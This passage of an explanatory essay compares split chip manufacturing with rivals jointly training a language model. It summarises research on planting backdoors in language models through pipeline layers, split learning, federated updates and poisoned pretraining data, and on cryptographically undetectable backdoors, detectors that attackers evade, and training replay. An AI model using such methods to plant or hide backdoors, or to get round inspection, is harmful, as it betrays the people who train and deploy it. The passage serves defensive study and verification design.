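For the input x = 1, the right answer is 6. If a and b both start at 2, the output is 4. The software measures the error as (4 − 6)² = 4, then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as each weight increases. Here it is −8 for both weights, so increasing either slightly would reduce the error. The software then moves each weight by 0.05 times the size of the gradient, in the direction that reduces the error. Both weights rise by 0.4, reaching 2.4, and the output becomes 5.76, much closer to 6.

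A real model has billions of weights and learns from billions or trillions of words, but the principle is the same. Many different sets of weights can do the job equally well. In the tiny model, weights of 2 and 3 give the right answer, and so do 1 and 6. Which pair the software reaches depends on the starting weights and the training examples.

Rivals could divide this work in at least four ways:

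| Division | What a party sees | What it can change | Who holds the finished weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| By layers | Its own layers and the numbers its neighbours send | Its own weights and the numbers it sends on | Each party holds its own layers |
| By data | The whole model and its own data | Its own data and the updates it sends | Every party |
| By successive stages | The model it receives and its own data | Any weight, until it hands the model on | The last party, and anyone it gives a copy |
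| By secret shares | Its own data and random-looking numbers | Its own data, and the computation too if nothing checks it | Nobody, until the parties combine their shares |

### One participant in a pipeline

Engineers often divide a model by layers when it is too large for one machine, which they call pipeline parallelism. In the tiny model, one party could hold a and the other b, and neither would have to reveal its weight. The first party multiplies the input by a and sends the result, 2, to the second. The second multiplies it by b, finds the error, and sends back a gradient of −8, which the first party uses to adjust a.

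In a longer pipeline, a party in the middle receives activations (intermediate results) from the layers before it and gradients from the layers after it. It doesn't see the text going in or the answers coming out. It sees less than the first foundry does in split manufacturing, since the foundry can at least recognise the gates it makes.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tested whether someone in this position could still plant a backdoor. They divided Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, into four equal groups of layers and gave the attacker the second group. The participants trained the model on conversations about finance. The attacker wanted the finished model to answer dangerous requests, such as how to make malware, whenever the user included a trigger word.

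With the trigger word, the model answered 94 per cent of the dangerous requests, compared with 20 per cent after the same training without an attacker. The honest participants would have had trouble noticing the attack, because it hardly affected the model's error on financial conversations the model had not seen.

The researchers next trained the finished model to respond safely to dangerous requests. A backdoor that the attacker had introduced gradually still worked more than 60 per cent of the time, but the training erased one inserted all at once at the beginning. Further training is therefore a partial remedy at best, and the parties could not tell which kind of backdoor they faced.

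These percentages come from one small model and one trigger word. The attack, the safety training and the test all drew on the same collection of dangerous requests, so the results might differ with other requests. The attacker also knew the starting model and which layers it would hold, and nobody used a defence. The experiment is weak evidence of how often such an attack would work on a leading model, but it does show that a party holding a quarter of the layers can plant a backdoor without seeing the text.

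A real rival might have more control than this attacker, who was confined to the middle layers. If two parties divided a model in half, one would hold the first layers and the other the last. Ersoy and colleagues left out both ends because a party there can use other attacks, such as altering the prompts directly.

### Checking the numbers between layers

The participants could place checkers between the groups of layers. In *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), several workers each have a copy of the same group and process different examples. A trusted checker keeps a running average of the activations and gradients they send, flags values that are too far from that average, and bans workers who repeatedly send such values.

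The team tested this on a model with 0.6 billion weights and 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. Without the checks, workers who sent zeros instead of activations raised the model's final prediction error from 3.82 to 11.76. With the checks, the system caught all these attackers within about seven steps, and the final error was 3.81.

The checks missed some weaker attacks, in which workers reversed the signs of some or all of the numbers in their gradients, and the final error rose to between 3.89 and 3.99. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, attackers who stay below the detection threshold can do only limited damage to training. This is reassuring if the attacker wants to ruin the model, but much less so if the attacker wants a backdoor, because a good backdoor does not change the average error, and Ersoy's attacker had almost no effect on it.

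The defence also depends on assumptions that rivals would struggle to meet. The checkers must be trustworthy, honest workers must hold the first and last layers, and training must begin with a period in which no one cheats. More than half the workers holding each group of layers must also be honest. If one rival holds a whole group and cheats, the checker has no numbers from honest workers to compare with the rival's.

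The parties could instead give each rival a copy of every group of layers. With two equal rivals, a cheat would control half the copies, which is still too many. With three, it would control a third, and the comparison could work if the other two were honest. But each rival would then have the whole model, so dividing it by layers would no longer hide any of it from them.

### When the two sides have different roles

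Split learning also divides a model by layers, but usually between clients with private data and a server with more computing power. The clients run the first layers on their own data and send the results, called embeddings, to the server. According to *SecureSplit* (2026), the server sees neither the clients' data nor their part of the model. In *ZORRO* (2025), the clients keep the last layers as well as the first, and the server holds only the middle, so no party ever has the whole model.

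A dishonest client can plant a backdoor by altering its data or the embeddings it sends. This is harder for the server, as *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains, because it can't see the original inputs or put a trigger in them. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), a review of attacks, describes one called Dullahan that gets around this by hiding the backdoor in the server's own layers. The attack has a high success rate and leaves the model's ordinary performance intact.

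A server can also change what the client's layers learn by sending misleading gradients, which the client uses to adjust its weights. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes an attack that uses this to make honest clients train their layers to suit the server's backdoor. Split manufacturing has no equivalent. The second foundry may connect the first foundry's transistors wrongly, but it can't make the first foundry build different ones.

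*ZORRO* assumes that the server won't collude with dishonest clients, because its reputation would suffer if anyone found out. That is plausible for a company that sells computing services, but reputation is a weaker safeguard between governments that already suspect each other.

### Dividing the data

In federated learning, each party trains its own copy of the model on its own data. The parties then share and combine their updates, which are the changes training made to the weights, and start another round. Every party ends up with the finished model without having to hand over its data.

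The simplest way to combine updates is to average them, but this gives a cheat considerable influence. If three parties propose to change a weight by 0.2, 0.3 and 10, the average is 3.5. Using the median, 0.3, would limit the damage. But if there are two parties, proposing 0.2 and 10, nobody can tell from the numbers alone which one is cheating. The updates may differ for an innocent reason, such as the parties having data in different languages. A careful attacker would also avoid a number as conspicuous as 10.

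*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment in which 16 participants trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model, without a central server by exchanging adapters, small sets of additional weights, with their neighbours. One participant was an attacker whose backdoor made the model refuse to answer when its input contained a trigger. For the first twelve rounds, even the worst-affected honest participant's model behaved almost as if there were no attack, but then the backdoor's success rate climbed sharply.

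A test for the backdoor's effects during those early rounds could easily have passed every honest participant's model. The same paper proposes that participants check their neighbours' adapters and share the results, so that others can catch a backdoor that one has missed. The method depends on most participants being honest. That may be a reasonable assumption in a group of 16, but if one of two rivals cheats, there is no honest majority.

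### Training in successive stages

Developers usually train a language model in several stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions, complete tasks and give answers that people prefer. Rivals could take one stage each. This would be the easiest division to organise, because they would only have to hand over the model a few times instead of exchanging numbers throughout training.

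The party that trains the model first needs its influence to survive later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this by training three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Poisoned text made up at most 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. The backdoors survived three stages of post-training on clean data, which turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

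Each model saw 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so a tenth of a per cent could amount to 100 million poisoned tokens. A rival in charge of pretraining could easily supply that many. The other side could search for suspicious passages if it had access to all the data, though it might not know what to look for.

Rivals could also sabotage later stages of training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a threat model with a separate attack at each stage of post-training, one on the example answers and others on the data about which answers people prefer. Both rivals could therefore plant backdoors, each during its own turn.

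The last party to train the model has an advantage because it receives all the weights and can change any of them, and nobody trains the model afterward. It is in a similar position to the second foundry, which receives wafers with the lower layers already on them. If each rival insisted on a final round of safety training to remove whatever the other had added, they would never agree on who should go last. Nuclear inspectors and their hosts have the same difficulty when both want to be the last to examine a machine.

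### Computing on secret shares

Rivals could also train a model without any of them seeing the weights, by splitting the numbers used in training into random shares, as Myst does with a key. With 101 as the fixed number again, two parties could split a weight of 20 into 63 and 58, and a second number, 30, into 90 and 41. Each party adds its two shares and removes any multiples of 101, which gives 52 and 99. Those add up to 151, or 50 after subtracting 101, so the parties get the correct sum of 20 and 30 without either of them learning those two numbers.

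Multiplication is harder. If the parties split one number into a₁ and a₂ and another into b₁ and b₂, the product is:

(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁

Each party can compute one of the first two terms alone. The last two terms combine shares from both sides, so the parties have to exchange disguised numbers to compute them. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining the 4-billion-weight model in the poisoning experiment takes about 10²¹ multiplications. Software can handle many of these in each exchange, but training would still be much slower than usual. Ersoy and colleagues describe homomorphic encryption, a related method that computes on encrypted numbers, as still far from practical for training.

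Even if secret sharing added little overhead, it would not stop data poisoning. A protocol with checks against cheating can ensure that every party follows the agreed steps, but those steps include training on whatever data each party supplies. If that data stays secret, the other parties can't inspect it, so a computation carried out correctly could still produce a model with a backdoor they had no chance to notice.

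### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

The facts about chips and training come from published work, but the parallels between them are inferences. Researchers in the two fields studied different attackers and did not design their experiments to compare chips with training.

Division by layers is most like split manufacturing, because each party makes some of the layers and passes on only part of what it knows. The likeness is limited, though. A foundry is supposed to copy a fixed design, so an inspector with the layout can tell which gates are wrong, but a trainer helps to create the product. If one party in the tiny model ends up with a weight of 1, nobody can call that weight wrong just by looking at it, because 1 and 6 work as well as 2 and 3.

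The parties could narrow this gap by agreeing in advance on the starting weights, the data, its order and every other setting that affects the result. They would then have something closer to a layout, and they could use training replay to check whether the recorded steps lead to the declared weights.

Training also adapts the honest layers to a tampered one. Suppose the first party holds its weight at 1 and ignores the gradients. The second party keeps training honestly, and its weight rises to 6, which makes the output correct without any adjustment by the first party. The gates on a chip don't adjust this way, so a saboteur has to make sure the altered chip still works. Ersoy's experiment is consistent with this difference but doesn't measure it, because the researchers did not separate the effect of the honest layers from that of the attack. Adaptation can also work against a saboteur,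 as it did when safety training erased the backdoor inserted all at once.

Secrecy protects rivals less than it protects a chip buyer. Split manufacturing, like k-security, relies on the saboteur not knowing which gate to alter. Ersoy's attacker did not have to find a particular target, because it used the layers it already held. It did not need to see the other participants' weights or data during the joint training, but it did need to know the starting model and where its own layers fitted in. The researchers think an attacker that didn't know its position could prepare for every possible one, though this would take more work.

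Hiding the starting model would be a more serious obstacle to this attack, but it would also make the honest parties' work harder to check. A single chip buyer can keep the complete design, hide part of it from the foundry and later compare the finished chip with the full design. In joint training, each rival that needs to check the work is also a possible saboteur, so hiding information to prevent sabotage also keeps it from an inspector.

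Dividing a model is much easier in practice than dividing a chip. Two foundries have to align their masks, protect half-finished wafers and reveal trade secrets to each other, while two trainers only have to exchange numbers in an agreed format. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model with 176 workers, some of them malicious, and its final error was only 0.05 higher than without an attack. However, pipelines need fast connections and are disrupted when a participant drops out. As with Sandia's damaged wafers, it can also be hard to tell who caused a fault. A small error in an early layer may grow as it passes through later ones and make an honest party look guilty.

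A saboteur among rivals also has different motives from one at a foundry, who does not have to use the chips they ruin. Rivals who train a model together presumably want to use it, so a saboteur among them has good reason to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour and change only what it does after a secret trigger. A backdoor is therefore a more likely threat than the crude disruption that Dolatabadi's checks catch best. The exception is a rival that has secretly trained a better model elsewhere, as LawAI fears, and would gain from making the joint one worse.

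## Can a finished model be checked better than a finished chip?

A trained model is a file of numbers, so it is much easier to examine than a chip. Anyone who has the file can read every weight exactly, make unlimited copies and run any test without damaging the model, whereas photographing a chip's circuits destroys the chip. Two rivals can confirm that they hold the same model by comparing hashes of their files. They also don't need to test a sample of copies, because a check on one copy covers every copy with the same hash.

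Knowing what the weights should be is harder, because a model has no equivalent of a chip's layout to compare them with, and many different sets of weights perform equally well.

Searching for a trigger by trial and error is as hopeless for a model as it is for a chip. In a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, a four-token trigger could be any of 5.8 × 10¹⁸ combinations, about a third as many as for a 64-bit chip trigger. But a model learns its trigger approximately, while a chip's trigger responds only to the exact number. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that part of a trigger phrase often worked. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

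### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model to decide loan applications. The model is accurate, but the company can get any application approved by altering a few trivial details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

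The general construction works for any model that sorts inputs into classes. It uses a digital signature, which someone with a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the model's decision if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can find an application on which the altered model and the original give different answers.

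The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. It applies when the bank can only send the model inputs and see its answers. A bank that also had the weights might notice the signature checker, but still couldn't trigger the backdoor. This gives the attacker an advantage over using a chip trojan triggered by a fixed secret number, which an engineer could read from the altered netlist.

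The other construction withstands inspection of the weights and the training data, but it applies to a narrow class of models. One example is a network with a single hidden layer whose weights the software draws at random and never adjusts, so training changes only the output layer. The company follows this procedure on honest data, except that it draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. It can then reverse the model's decision on any input by adding a secret set of numbers to that input.

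No efficient test can distinguish these weights from honestly generated ones without solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers rely on the same kind of problem for encryption that should resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a version, based on a different assumption, for another network with one hidden layer. Using the backdoor is risky for the company, because anyone who sees the same input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover the secret.

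Neither result shows that someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary large language model. The signature checker might be visible in the weights. The hidden pattern needs a layer that training doesn't change, but developers usually adjust every layer of a language model many times, and the researchers left open whether the pattern could survive that. Still, if their assumptions hold, nobody will devise an inspection that works for every kind of model and every backdoor.

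They also showed how to rewrite any network so that further training has no effect on it. Rivals therefore can't be sure that a final round of safety training will remove a backdoor, although whoever ran the training would probably notice that it had changed nothing.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends these results to models that the developer has obfuscated, or rewritten after training so that nobody can work out how they function. This requires stronger cryptographic assumptions, and the methods are far too slow to use. Rivals could also refuse to accept an obfuscated model.

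*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the hidden-pattern idea to networks with many layers. The first layer must still consist of random weights that training never changes, and it must compress its input heavily. The later layers must not exaggerate or suppress differences too much. Under these conditions, even an inspector with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing at detecting the backdoor. The backdoor gives the trainer a secret change that can be added to any input, making the input very different while hardly affecting the model's output. The paper also describes a 2026 construction by other researchers for pretrained image classifiers, which is closer to models in use but has a weaker guarantee.

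### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

Their starting point is an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 101, and gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of questions. A user who wants 20 + 30 can pick a random number, say 45, and ask three other questions:

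1. What is 20 + 45? The answer is 65.
2. What is 30 − 45? The answer is −15, which becomes 86 after adding 101.
3. What is 65 + 86? The answer is 151, which becomes 50 after subtracting 101.

All three answers will be right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common result, that result will almost always be right, even if the user doesn't know which questions the program gets wrong.

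Goldwasser and colleagues turned this into a defence against a saboteur who chooses which inputs to corrupt. The defender queries the model on random but related inputs and combines the answers. The result is essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. Rivals would find this useful because they could apply it without accusing anyone.

However, the defender has to know something about the task. The proofs cover tasks in which the right answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or one of a class of simple logical rules that includes small decision trees. Nobody knows how to break a request to a language model into random related requests whose answers can be combined into the right one. The 2022 paper had instead proposed adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, but a saboteur who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that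 still works.

### Four years of blind tests

Most backdoors that researchers have planted come from poisoned data, and detectors find many of those. IARPA, which had earlier funded split manufacturing, started the TrojAI program in 2020 to develop such detectors. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of challenge rounds. Evaluators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and elsewhere trained sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages. The evaluators ran these detectors on models the teams had never seen. Public research on chip trojans has few blind tests of this kind.

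The rounds began with image classifiers and went on to language, game-playing and cybersecurity models. The two best approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models when the inspector has clean and backdoored examples to learn from, but it gets much worse as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that makes it misbehave. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

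In the main language-model round, the evaluators used only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The best detectors from four teams separated the clean models from the backdoored ones perfectly. The evaluators then tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was about as good as guessing. The sample was small, and detectors in an earlier round had lost little accuracy in a similar test. But a perfect score on reliable backdoors is weak reassurance, because a saboteur who can try a trigger repeatedly may accept one that works half the time.

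Detectors also tended to become too specialised in the models they were developed on, and false alarms persisted throughout the program. Some false alarms came from real weaknesses in clean models. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. Rivals who found such a shortcut might never agree on whether it was sabotage. Even when the teams found a backdoor, they could not guarantee that they had completely removed it.

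### Scanners for language models

TrojAI did not test models with more than about seven billion weights, and its final report calls the traditional methods obsolete for today's massive language models. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

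1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings to get varied text.
2. Look for strings of characters that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts, and check for signs of a trigger. The model may pay the piece unusual attention, become much more predictable or give very different answers.
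4. Try the most suspicious pieces to see whether they set off a backdoor.

The scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need a clean model for comparison or any knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model produce a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the six models tested that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5 per cent of the time.

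The scanner depends on the trigger appearing in the model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was a subject and a tone, obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated passages was related to the backdoor. The researchers did not run the complete scanner, but it would have had very little relevant text to analyze.

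*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that searches for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect, which shows what later training changed. It then measures how strongly the change affects each token in the vocabulary. Any training affects some tokens more than others, so the inspector needs about five clean models trained from the same base to learn what is normal. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

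The method picked out part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed completely against attackers who knew how it worked and trained their models to evade it, which they did without weakening the backdoor. Chip detectors also did badly against saboteurs who adapted to them. Khilar also found that the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time after all the weights the method examines were restored to their original values, so finding a trigger this way does not show how to remove the backdoor.

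The trusted base model is a golden reference, and rivals may not have one. If they start from a model they both trust and one of them trains it further, the other can subtract the original from the result. If one of them did the pretraining, the base model itself is suspect.

### Can anyone explain the whole model?

An inspector who understood how every part of a model worked would not need a reference to compare it with. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, have hoped to provide that understanding, but at least one leading team, at Google DeepMind, has stopped aiming for it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his group has turned from reverse-engineering whole models to work that it can test on today's models and connect to specific safety goals.

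TrojAI's evaluators had trouble explaining even a single backdoor. They used a standard technique to break a language model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features, but could not find one that corresponded to a backdoor they knew was there.

A backdoor seems easier to notice when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites research in which simple classifiers used the internal activity of deliberately backdoored models to detect when the models were about to misbehave. The classifiers scored above 99 per cent on a scale where guessing scores 50, even when their training examples gave no hint of the trigger. The same paper cautions that such results are not a general guarantee. TrojAI's evaluators also trained classifiers of this kind, which did almost perfectly when the model had learned to misbehave immediately after the trigger,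 but less well when the misbehaviour could come later. The evaluators had labelled examples of each trigger, which a real inspector would not have at the outset.

### Repeating the training

Rivals can also check how they arrived at the weights. A chip buyer who doubts a foundry can't usually make the chip again in a second advanced factory, but a party with enough computing power can repeat a training run. Training replay therefore offers a substitute for a golden reference:

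1. Before training, the parties agree on the code, the data and its order, and all the settings. Each keeps hashes of these files.
2. They choose the random seeds, which are the numbers from which the software generates the starting weights and every other random choice.
3. During training, the trainer regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights and anything else needed to continue, and sends out its hash.
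4. Once the hashes are fixed, a checker picks segments between checkpoints, repeats the training for each and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a version of this in *Proof-of-Learning*, originally to let developers show that a model was theirs. Their checker repeats only the training steps that changed the weights most, to save effort.

Repeating a random sample of training segments, like destroying a sample of chips to inspect them, can miss tampering that affects only a few. If a checker repeats 100 of 1,000 segments, the chance of catching a saboteur who tampered with one segment is 10 per cent, rising to over 99 per cent if the saboteur tampered with 50. But replay destroys nothing, so a checker with enough computing power can repeat every segment, which takes about as much computing as the original training. With enough machines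 it could take much less time, because the checkpoints let the checker run all the segments at once.

Storage is a smaller expense. A common training method keeps two running averages for each weight, so a checkpoint holds three numbers per weight. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint of a 4-billion-weight model takes about 48 gigabytes, and a thousand checkpoints would take about 48 terabytes.

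### When honest machines disagree

Two machines that both run the same training correctly may not get exactly the same weights, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and the small differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

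Jia and colleagues' checker therefore accepts a result close enough to the declared checkpoint, which makes some cheating possible. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) used less computation than honest training to forge records that passed the check.

Later systems make the results match exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results and records which way it rounded the close cases, so that the checker can round them the same way. This gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia processor, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. The result shows that exact replay is possible, but both models are tiny by current standards, so it gives little indication of the resources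 a leading model would require.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) fixes the order of the additions instead, so that different processors round in the same way. It also settles disputes between parties who run the same training and get different results. They compare their records to find the first operation on which they disagree, and a referee repeats only that operation. The result is correct as long as at least one party is honest. This suits rivals well, because each knows that it is honest, and they could find many referees able to check a single operation. But every party has to do the whole training run, and rivals who joined forces to share the cost may not want to pay for it twice.

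A trainer could instead supply a mathematical proof, as the untrusted chip does in the system designed by Wahby and colleagues. The checker then has little work to do and does not need to see the data. But proving is still very slow. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took 15 minutes to prove one training step for a model with 10 million weights.

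### What a perfect replay leaves open

A replay that matches to the last digit shows that the trainer followed the declared procedure. If the trainer chose the random seeds, that procedure could include one of the hidden-pattern backdoors, and the replay would reproduce it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the checker supply the random numbers or that several parties generate them together. Two rivals could generate a seed together in much the same way that the chips in Myst create a key, and the seed would be unpredictable as long as one of them was honest.

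The code and the data can also be harmful. Rivals can realistically read the training code line by line, but they can't read all the training text. If some of that text is poisoned, as in the pretraining experiment, an honest replay of the training run will produce the same backdoor.

Replay does narrow the saboteur's options. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers saboteurs who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, meaning the responses it learns to give. Examples that can teach one model to recognise a trigger can also teach a second model to recognise it. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the saboteur used can therefore reconstruct the rule for what counts as a trigger. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the saboteur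 and resisted reconstruction.

This result doesn't apply to the hidden-pattern backdoors, because they enter through the random numbers. A saboteur could also write a backdoor directly into the weights. A full replay with jointly chosen seeds would block both routes. A data supplier could still craft the training text, which Kaneko's proof does not cover. The defender also needs examples of the trigger to learn from, and may not get any until someone has used the backdoor.
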